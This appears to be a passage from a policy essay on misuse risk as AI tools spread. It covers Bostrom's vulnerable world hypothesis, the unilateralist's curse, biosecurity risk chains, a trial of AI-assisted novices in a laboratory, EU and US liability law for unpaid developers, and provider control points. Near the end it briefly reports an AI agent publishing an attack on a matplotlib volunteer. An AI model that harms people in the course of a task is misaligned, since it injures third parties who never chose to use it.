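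That limit may not last. AISI's tests suggest that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in this field by well under a year. Attackers can therefore expect better assistants each year, including open-weight ones that no company can switch off.

### What if mass destruction were easy?

Criminals who want money have a reason to leave their victims able to pay, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom is concerned with the few people who would destroy a city for no gain. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

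Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Physicists might have kept the secret for a while, but others would have rediscovered it. Governments couldn't have collected all the world's glass. Somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened, and others would have followed. He thinks we were lucky that a bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

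His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present state of things, in which police can't reliably prevent crimes, no world authority can settle the most serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over ten years.

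The hypothesis covers several kinds of danger, including wars in which striking first gives an advantage. The kind most relevant to individuals is the "Type-1" vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a tiny minority with apocalyptic motives could cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. If 1,000 people are able to, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If 10 million are able to, it is ten, even though people's motives are the same. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about biotechnology in an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of essays that criticises such arguments. He says that the pool of people who might include someone "omnicidal" grows enormously as access spreads.

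The danger depends on how much damage each attack can do, as well as how easy it is to carry out. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five moderately skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive if it were a small, bulky nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if it were a disease that could kill billions after a single release.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems right, though the hypothesis is hard to test. Another century without a catastrophic invention wouldn't refute it, since one might come next. The remedy he considers for the worst cases, constant surveillance of everybody, would itself be dangerous. The hypothesis is a good reason to look for technologies that are both easy to make and catastrophic, but it doesn't show whether AI is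 about to produce one.

### The unilateralist's curse

People can also cause a disaster while trying to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for everyone and acts only if she thinks the action would do more good than harm. If the action would actually do more harm than good, only one member has to misjudge it for the harm to happen.

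Suppose each person has a probability p of making that mistake. She avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n people who judge independently all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, it rises quickly:

| People able to act | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
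| 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

Wider access gives more people the chance to make the wrong decision, even if nobody becomes more reckless. For example, if 1,000 developers could each publish a dangerous program and 99% of them rightly decided against it, about ten would still publish it.

People are less likely to act on a terrible idea than on a moderately bad one, because fewer of them misjudge it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an action's true value is −1, and people's estimates vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile, and with four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

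One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other landowners could have done so earlier but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of land.

OpenClaw's release looks a little like this, since larger companies had reportedly held back over security concerns. But the curse is about actions that do more harm than good, and it isn't clear that the release did.

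### What if people share mistakes, or ask each other?

The formula assumes people make mistakes independently. They often don't, because they read the same papers, work in the same field and may now ask the same few AI models for advice.

If everybody's judgement were identical, the chance that somebody makes the mistake would stay at 1% even with 1,000 people. Most real groups are somewhere between identical and independent judgement. Suppose that nine times in ten the danger is obvious and nobody misses it, but one time in ten the evidence is misleading and each person has a 10% chance of being fooled. An individual's overall chance of a mistake is still 1%. With 100 people, the chance that somebody acts is about 10%, compared with 63% if their mistakes were independent. Adding more people would never push it above 10%.

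Shared mistakes therefore make the formula overstate how much the risk rises with the number of people. But when the whole group is wrong in the same way, asking a colleague doesn't help.

Asking colleagues works much better when their mistakes are independent. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, five people each have a 16% chance of misjudging the action. If any of them can act alone, the chance that somebody mistakenly does is about 58%. If they agree to follow a majority vote, at least three have to be wrong for the action to go ahead, and the chance falls to about 3%.

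Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to get some of this benefit. People can share what they know, hold a vote, follow existing laws and customs, or imagine how a vote would go. Someone who can't contact the others can still require stronger evidence before acting, because if she is the only one who wants to go ahead, she is probably mistaken. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever her estimate of the value is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and if four could, for about 1.

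Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on combining DNA from different species until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. They were a small profession and knew who the others were. A developer at home may not know who else is considering the same release, and describing a dangerous program to strangers to get their opinion may spread the idea.

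Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because the drug goes through years of trials before it reaches patients. Markets depend on entrepreneurs who are mostly wrong. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 he expected future AI to involve all three.

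Armstrong was less worried about small companies than large ones, since regulators can more easily stop a small company's product after its release. For free software, the opposite may be true. Regulators can order a large company to withdraw a product, but by the time they hear of a popular free program, strangers may already have thousands of copies.

There is also a good case that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who acted against the majority and were right, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that conformity, loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history, although they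 suspect that we remember successful rebels better than failed ones.

Most software is like the essay's examples. If Torvalds had needed a majority of operating-system designers to approve Linux, he might never have released it, and if the kernel had been bad, the worst likely result was that people would delete it. The curse justifies caution about the few releases that are both irreversible and potentially very harmful, but it is a poor reason to discourage the rest.

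### Why serious harm is hard

Many writers on biological weapons think the number of people able to do great harm is still tiny, because an attack requires a long series of steps and a failure at any one of them ends it.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask in *Who Should We Fear More* whether the many people with few resources are more dangerous than the few with a lot. They model an attack as a chain of steps. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with her "power" (money, skill and equipment), slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones.

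A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the model behaves. Suppose 100,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, while ten well-equipped groups each have a 90% chance. If all of them try once, the expected numbers of successes are:

| Steps in the chain | Amateurs | Well-equipped groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 |

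An attack that requires five or more steps most likely comes from a well-equipped group, even though amateurs outnumber these groups by 10,000 to one. Amateurs are the likelier source only when an attack requires four steps or fewer. *Who Should We Fear More* similarly concludes that an attacker is probably powerful, but that weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number of necessary steps falls. Montague (2023) summarises the paper as saying that amateurs as a class are the main danger, but the paper's abstract supports this only for attacks with few steps.

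How much AI could help an amateur depends on which steps it makes easier. If it doubled her chance at each of five steps, her chance of completing all five would rise 32-fold, and in the example above amateurs would become the main danger. But suppose she already has a 90% chance at four of the steps and a 1% chance at the fifth. Her overall chance is about 0.66%, and if AI made the four easy steps certain, it would rise only to 1%. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, too, the most difficult step is the main limit on people. The dispute about AI and biological weapons is largely about whether AI helps with that step.

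Practitioners tend to doubt that wider access to AI makes one person dangerous. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away thinking that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may not make this much easier in the near term. Earlier predictions that biology would become easy for amateurs also failed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, which treats the threat from amateur biologists as a myth, quotes a 2003 article's claim that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off" and a 2008 article's scenario in which anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage.

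The record fits the risk-chain model fairly well. Swiss life scientists quoted in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* could point to only one large-scale misuse of research in their field, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that one person had sent them, but he was an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory. He died before a trial, and some scientists still doubt that he did it. If the FBI was right, one person could carry out such an attack if he had an Army laboratory's equipment.

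In an article with the former Pentagon official Rebecca Hersman, Nelson herself has since complained that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. Mauroni reports their remark in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a less reassuring explanation for the same record. Its author thinks that attacks have been rare because the technology was too hard, and that plenty of people would cause a catastrophe if they could. If so, we can't rely on attacks staying rare once the hard step becomes easy. Counting past attacks can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict very few.

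The chain also explains why computer crime has changed sooner. A cyberattack often has fewer physical steps, and the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. An attacker with a 1% chance against each target can try 600 of them and expect six successes. Someone who fails in a laboratory has used up weeks and materials, and may not know which step went wrong.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

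The best direct test is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to the internet and AI models, and the other half the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that used harmless materials but required the same kinds of skill as making a virus from its genetic sequence.

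The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the number of successes by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

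Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

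The same pooled model put the gain for completing all three core tasks at only 1.3-fold, though this estimate is very uncertain. If three steps were independent, a 1.4-fold gain at each would multiply into a gain of about 2.7-fold. A smaller gain would make sense if the same talented people tended to pass every task and the hardest task stopped nearly everyone else, with or without AI.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. The AI group's opinion of the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the group without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on the task that required working with genetic sequences, they often made mistakes that beginners couldn't recognize.

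A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied, and combine the tasks into one project, which no participant had to do. But she might also have more than the trial's eight weeks, newer models and more skill with AI than the participants had. Four in ten of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

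Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. This matters because AI coding tools went from slowing experienced programmers down to speeding them up within about a year. Laboratory skill may improve more slowly, since a model can't give anyone steadier hands, but better models might stop making the errors with genetic sequences. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about what a determined person could do now.

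### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models, and in computer security they have some advantages. A company can legally search its full source code for flaws before releasing the software. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, seven teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. If AI companies release their best models to defenders first, defenders can also have several months to use them before open-weight models catch up.

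But a repair protects only the people who install it. Suppose that 2,000 organisations have a flaw in their systems, and a criminal working alone has time to attack five a month. AI helps defenders reduce the number of vulnerable organisations to 500, but it also lets the criminal attack 17 a month. The monthly number of victims more than triples, because she still has more targets than she has time to attack. Better defence reduces the harm she does only when she has trouble finding targets. The organisations that remain vulnerable are likely to be small ones, such as clinics, churches and local councils, that have nobody to install the repair.

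Defence against image abuse is much weaker. A woman can't alter her photographs to stop software from making fake nudes from them, so she can only avoid the risk by never posting any. A program that identifies fakes can help a website remove them, but many victims are just as humiliated when everyone knows the picture is fake.

After a biological attack, AI may help design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions, while a contagious disease spreads by itself. Defenders do better before an attack, because the attacker has to complete many steps and they can intervene at several of them. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* recommends layering safeguards across several steps for this reason. Some of these safeguards, such as checking who is ordering synthetic DNA, work regardless of how good the attacker's AI model is. They would be especially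 valuable if they kept the hardest step from becoming easier.

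## Can the law reach a developer who has no company?

Governments can investigate, sue or imprison a developer who has no company, but they have rarely managed to remove software once other people had copies. Recent laws in Europe and the United States put almost no duties on someone who gives a program away. In Europe, she takes on more duties when she starts making money from it.

### PGP and the export rules

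In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypts email so that only the intended reader can decode it. The US Senate was considering a resolution that makers of secure equipment should leave a way in for the government. *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* explains that he wanted the public to have encryption before it became illegal, and that he gave PGP away so that it would spread.

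American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Somebody posted PGP to Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, and people abroad were soon using it. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years and once questioned him at an airport without his lawyer. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging anybody or giving a reason. His lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested several possible reasons in *News Release*, including that Zimmermann might have broken no law and that the government might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site wasn't an export. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal.

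Despite the investigation, PGP became the most widely used email encryption software in the world, with no funding, paid staff or company behind it, according to Stanford CIS's *Phil Zimmermann*. In 1995 MIT Press printed the whole program as a book, in type that a scanner could read. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, admitted that it was mostly "boring source code" but thought civil liberties were at stake. The government had treated another book of encryption code as public information but had ruled that a floppy disk containing essentially the same code was a defence article. MIT Press asked the State Department which rule applied to PGP and was still waiting for an answer when Zimmermann made his declaration. In 2000 the government largely stopped requiring licences for publicly available encryption code.

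### Gnutella and the company that changed its mind

Justin Frankel and Tom Pepper wrote the file-sharing program Gnutella as employees of Nullsoft, a small firm that AOL had recently bought. They put it online on March 14, 2000. AOL, which was about to merge with the owner of a large record company, removed it the next day and told Nullsoft to stop work on it.

Thousands of people had already downloaded Gnutella. They didn't have the source code, but within days programmers had worked out how copies of the program communicated and begun to write compatible programs. One of these, gtk-gnutella, appeared in April 2000, and its developers released an update in October 2026. By late 2007 Gnutella was the most popular file-sharing network, with an estimated share of over 40%.

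Napster, an earlier service, had kept a central index of files that a court could shut down. Gnutella users' computers instead passed searches directly to one another, but the law could still reach companies that made Gnutella programs. In October 2010 an American judge ordered LimeWire to close, and the company used a switch in its software to disconnect recent versions. The network shrank noticeably, but within two weeks unnamed developers had released a LimeWire that didn't depend on the company's servers. Legal action against a popular distributor can therefore reduce a program's use even when it can't end it.

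### Tornado Cash and the developer who stayed

Anyone can trace payments on Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network. Roman Storm and two partners launched Tornado Cash in 2019 to prevent this tracing. Users pay equal amounts into a pool and later withdraw the money to a new account, using a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The core program runs on Ethereum itself, and in 2020 the developers gave up the power to change it.

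Criminals also used Tornado Cash to hide stolen money. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022, then lifted them in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*. The core program kept running throughout.

In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It couldn't agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges. Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard Storm's request to be acquitted on every count at a hearing in April but didn't rule on it, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. An observer said she was considering end-of-year dates for a retrial.

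Storm's lawyers argue that he maintained lawful software that ordinary people use, and that he couldn't control what criminals did with it. Prosecutors reply that his continuing work helped money launderers and that he profited from them. Much of the case therefore concerns what he did after releasing the software. If the prosecutors are right, a developer who keeps maintaining a program may face more legal risk than one who abandons it after release, even though maintenance usually makes users safer.

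### Is publishing code a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Programmers read one another's source code to learn how something works, so some argue that a law against publishing code is a law against expressing ideas. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the main precedents in February 2026.

In the first case, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish an encryption program. Two of three judges held in 1999 that his source code was expressive, because cryptographers use code to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The third thought code was a tool for encrypting messages, whatever else people did with it. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding. In 2000 another court went further and treated all source code as protected.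 It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

Protected speech can still be regulated. The court in the 2000 case chose a test called intermediate scrutiny, which allows a restriction if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't limit much more speech than necessary. It left a lower court to apply the test to the export rules. In 2001, a third court held that instructions to a computer are never protected as such, and upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

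The 2026 case narrowed the argument further. Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer. The company argued that all code is protected speech, but the Third Circuit disagreed and compared writing purely functional code to building a car engine. The court didn't decide whether the gun files were speech, and dismissed the claim because the company had provided too little information about them and how people used them.

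Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates something, or covers it only with further evidence that the code is expressive. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25 (Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026), so the justices had not yet decided whether to take the case.

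An agent harness's source code would probably qualify even under the stricter approach, because other developers study and adapt it. OpenClaw's skills seem even more likely to qualify, since they are mostly written in ordinary English, though a model also acts on them. A model's parameters are a weaker case, because nobody can read an idea in billions of numbers.

Even if courts fully accepted the argument, it would protect only the act of publishing, and only from American governments. AOL, as a private company, was free to delete Gnutella from its own site. The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate a business, and a developer who runs a service for other people can expect similar treatment. European law has no equally strong rule protecting code.

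### Which laws cover individuals?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts free, open-source AI systems from most of its rules. The exemption doesn't cover banned uses, high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, or transparency duties such as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI. An amendment in 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. From December 2, 2026, it also bans AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, so the exemption wouldn't protect anyone who released a program like DeepNude now.

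The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Someone who releases one with open weights and a free licence can skip most of the technical documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

These rules seldom affect people who adapt an existing model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if she uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost roughly $2 million at the price per operation of Karpathy's $73 training run. If she can't find out how much computing the original used, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a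 third of 10²³ operations, which would cost about $60,000 at the same price. If she passes the threshold, her duties cover only the modification. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act, and a court could read it differently.

The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 11, 2027, they must also ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. None of this applies to open-source software that its developer doesn't supply commercially.

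The same Act creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source steward. This is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. It must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't fine it. OpenClaw's foundation looks like a steward. A private individual can't be one because the definition requires a legal entity, so a lone developer has either all the duties of a manufacturer or none.

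The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which each member state has to write into national law, applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds such software into its own product and a defect in it injures someone, the company is liable, not the volunteer who wrote the software.

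American state laws on frontier models set thresholds far above what an individual can reach. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. At Karpathy's price, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $180 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same figures and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also uses computing and revenue thresholds. These laws don't cover someone who writes a harness but trains no model, however many users she has.

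### From free release to paid hosting

Suppose Lena, a programmer in Dublin, spends her evenings writing an agent harness that calls a rented model. She publishes it under an open-source licence and earns nothing from it. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive impose no duties on her. A user who suffers a loss could still sue her for negligence under national law, but would have to show that she had been careless.

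A lone developer may have one duty under the AI Act. Providers must design their systems so that if a user's agent sends a message to his brother, for example, the brother can tell that an AI wrote it. It is unclear whether a hobbyist counts as a provider, because many of the Act's definitions depend on commercial supply. Adding a short automatic notice that an AI wrote the message would be an easy precaution.

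Next, Lena accepts €1,500 a month in sponsorship from users and a few companies, who ask for nothing in return. Under the introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act, donations can be a sign of commercial activity if they exceed the cost of developing and providing the software, but not if the developer has no intention of making a profit. If she spends €500 on testing and treats the other €1,000 as pay for a day's work each week, she probably has no new duties. The text has no rule for valuing a volunteer's time, so a very generous sponsor could put that in doubt.

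A sponsor who expects something in return can change her legal position. Suppose a company pays her €5,000 a month to answer its questions first, far more than the help costs her. This is in effect a support contract. She would probably become a manufacturer, with an immediate duty to report exploited flaws, and she would be liable for defects in versions she released from then on. She might also lose the AI Act's open-source exemption, since the Act's introduction treats paid technical support as a way of making money from the software.

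Finally, Lena charges €10 a month to run the harness for people who don't want to install it. The Product Liability Directive covers software that customers use over the internet, so it now clearly applies to her. If a defect makes the agent delete a customer's family photographs, the customer can claim compensation without showing that she was careless. He must show the defect, the loss and the link between them, though a court can order her to hand over evidence. The Directive wouldn't compensate him for lost business files or for money stolen from his bank account, even though stolen passwords have been among the most common harms from OpenClaw's skills.

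The Cyber Resilience Act covers online processing only when it is part of a product, for example when it supports an app that customers install. If Lena offers such an app, she is a manufacturer. She may also struggle to argue that the free download is still non-commercial, because it brings customers to her paid service. But the authorities can't fine small businesses for missing the 24-hour deadline.

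The AI Act's transparency duties now very likely apply to her hosted service, and data-protection law applies because she handles customers' emails. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to her only if she sells the harness for a high-risk purpose. If a customer turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants, the customer takes on those duties.

| Law | Free release | Donations that only cover costs | Paid hosting with an app |
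|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Perhaps transparency | Perhaps transparency | Transparency |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None | None | Reporting exploited flaws now, other security duties from December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | None | None | Liability for defects without proof of carelessness |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | None | None | None |

The duties in the table don't depend on the number of users. Lena could have no duty to fix a serious flaw in the free version, even with three million people using it, but take on many duties by hosting it for 50 customers.

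### Should unpaid developers be liable?

The main argument for liability is that the developer can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose Lena's harness has 10,000 users, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing €500 because she left a safety setting off, for an expected loss of €50,000 a year. Changing the setting and dealing with the complaints would take €2,000 worth of her time and reduce the expected loss to €5,000 a year. She ought to make the change, but the losses fall on other people, and users tend to complain more about restrictions than about risks. If she had to pay for the damage, she would have a strong reason to change the setting.

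Liability can also compensate victims, who may have nobody else to sue. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal personality, so a court can't hold it responsible, and that its actions have consequences for the user it acts for.

The argument against liability is that Lena doesn't share in the benefits of her work. Suppose the harness is worth €20 a year to each user, or €200,000 in total. If she is liable for every loss, she faces a bill of about €7,000 in the first year, even after making the change. A company could cover this by raising its price by 70 cents per user, but Lena gives the harness away, so her sensible choice is to withdraw it. Users would then lose far more than the €5,000 of harm that remained.

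Other people's products may depend on such work. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component for recording what a program does. A few volunteers maintained it, and companies and governments worldwide had built it into their systems. Supporters of liability can cite the damage, while opponents can ask who would have repaired the flaw if fear of lawsuits had made the volunteers quit. There is little evidence on how many would quit. But defending a case can be ruinous even for a developer who wins. Zimmermann was never charged, yet his defense took hundreds of hours of legal work, which his lawyers donated.

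Liability also deters less when the developer has little money. Someone with €20,000 in savings can't pay a €5 million claim, so beyond a certain point larger damages don't make her more careful. Liability has no effect on a developer whom nobody can identify, such as Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto.

A rule based on negligence avoids much of the problem. Lena would have to spend the €2,000, since leaving the setting off would be careless, but she wouldn't owe the remaining €5,000. Liability without proof of carelessness makes more sense for developers who charge, because they can spread the cost over their customers or buy insurance. EU law draws roughly this line, which seems right for most software.

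The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap for personal agents. It protects people from defects in free components by making the company that sells the finished product pay, but many people install OpenClaw directly, with no company in between. If an agent damages its own user's files, leaving the user with the loss is tolerable, because he chose to install free software. That is harder to defend when an agent harms someone who never installed it. For example, one agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer. To get compensation, he would have to find the agent's owner or show that a developer had been careless.

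## Where else can rules act, if not on the developer?

A programmer who gives away an agent harness may have no legal duties, but the harness still depends on other people. A company runs the model, a website hosts the code, and many users install the harness on a computer that belongs to their employer. Each of these is a control point, a place in the chain from model to user where someone can refuse, check or limit a tool's use. The people in charge of a control point can usually act much faster than a court, but they can't control every use of the tool, because people can copy the code or run open-weight models.

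| Who can act | What they can do | Rough speed once they notice a problem | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Suspend accounts, limit harnesses, check identities | Minutes to weeks | Open-weight models and rival providers |
| Cloud company | Shut down a server | Hours | Home computers and other clouds |
| Code or model host | Take files off its site | Hours to days | Copies people already have |
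| App store or package registry | Reject or remove an app or add-on | Minutes for a scan, days for human review | Direct downloads and installed copies |
| Organisation that installs the tool | Block it on its own machines and network | Hours to days | Everyone else's machines |

### What model providers changed in 2026

The provider of a rented model receives every request a harness makes, so it can act against particular users or tools. Google did this in February 2026. Some OpenClaw users had signed in through Antigravity, Google's platform for AI agents, to use Gemini models at a subsidised price. According to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*, Google suspended many of them for breaking its terms and straining its servers. In a forum thread, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one user quoted a reply from Google's support staff, who cited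 a "zero tolerance policy" and said they couldn't reverse the suspension.

Anthropic instead changed its pricing on April 4, so that subscribers could no longer use their flat-rate plans to run OpenClaw but could still pay by the token. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that an agent working all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens, while a top subscription cost $200 a month. Probably few people ran agents that hard every day, but some said their costs would rise 10 to 50 times.

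Part of the expense came from how harnesses normally resend the whole conversation every time they call the model. If an agent makes 50 calls with the same 100,000 tokens in each, it sends 5 million tokens, which cost $15 at $3 per million. If the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charges a tenth of the price for repeated text, the bill is about $1.80. A harness that alters the start of the conversation on each call loses this saving. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Anthropic had designed its own tools to reuse as much text as possible, which third-party harnesses often didn't do.

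Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its closed product and then locking out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin had asked Anthropic to soften the change, and it gave them a week's delay. But The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) also reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote improvements for OpenClaw that made it reuse more text, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't only trying to hurt a rival.

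In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents. Developers complained that this was worth far less than the old arrangement, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes how OpenAI used the dispute to attract them to Codex. Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, the day it was due to begin. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits. Yet Anthropic's legal terms for Claude Code forbid developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or routing requests through their users' subscriptions, and they allow Anthropic to enforce this without notice. A developer building a harness would struggle to tell from these two documents what she may do.

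Providers also started checking who their customers were. In April, Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic says it uses the checks only for certain capabilities and for routine safety and compliance work (*Identity verification on Claude*). In February, OpenAI launched a programme that gives vetted people more help with computer security (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By April, it was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A lone developer can therefore qualify without an employer. After an identity check, the provider knows whom to report if something goes wrong, but still doesn't know what the customer intends.

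None of these measures affects someone who runs an open-weight model on her own hardware, because no provider receives her requests. They also leave the harness intact. When Anthropic raised the cost of using Claude, OpenClaw users could switch to OpenAI or a Chinese provider. De Mooy (2026), in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, makes a similar point about Anthropic's earlier legal letter to Steinberger: "The project was renamed, not contained." But she treats the letter as a response to OpenClaw's security problems, when it was a trademark complaint and was unlikely to contain the project.

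### Clouds, code hosts and registries

A cloud company can shut down a server within hours, but it would have trouble knowing which one to shut down, because a harness that calls a rented model uses very little computing and looks like any other small program. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so it is much easier to notice. Sastry and colleagues think computing power is a good target for policy for this reason, and also because AI chips are physical objects that officials can count, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small users alone. Such rules could slow down a company training a dangerous model, but would hardly affect someone who builds on a model that already exists.

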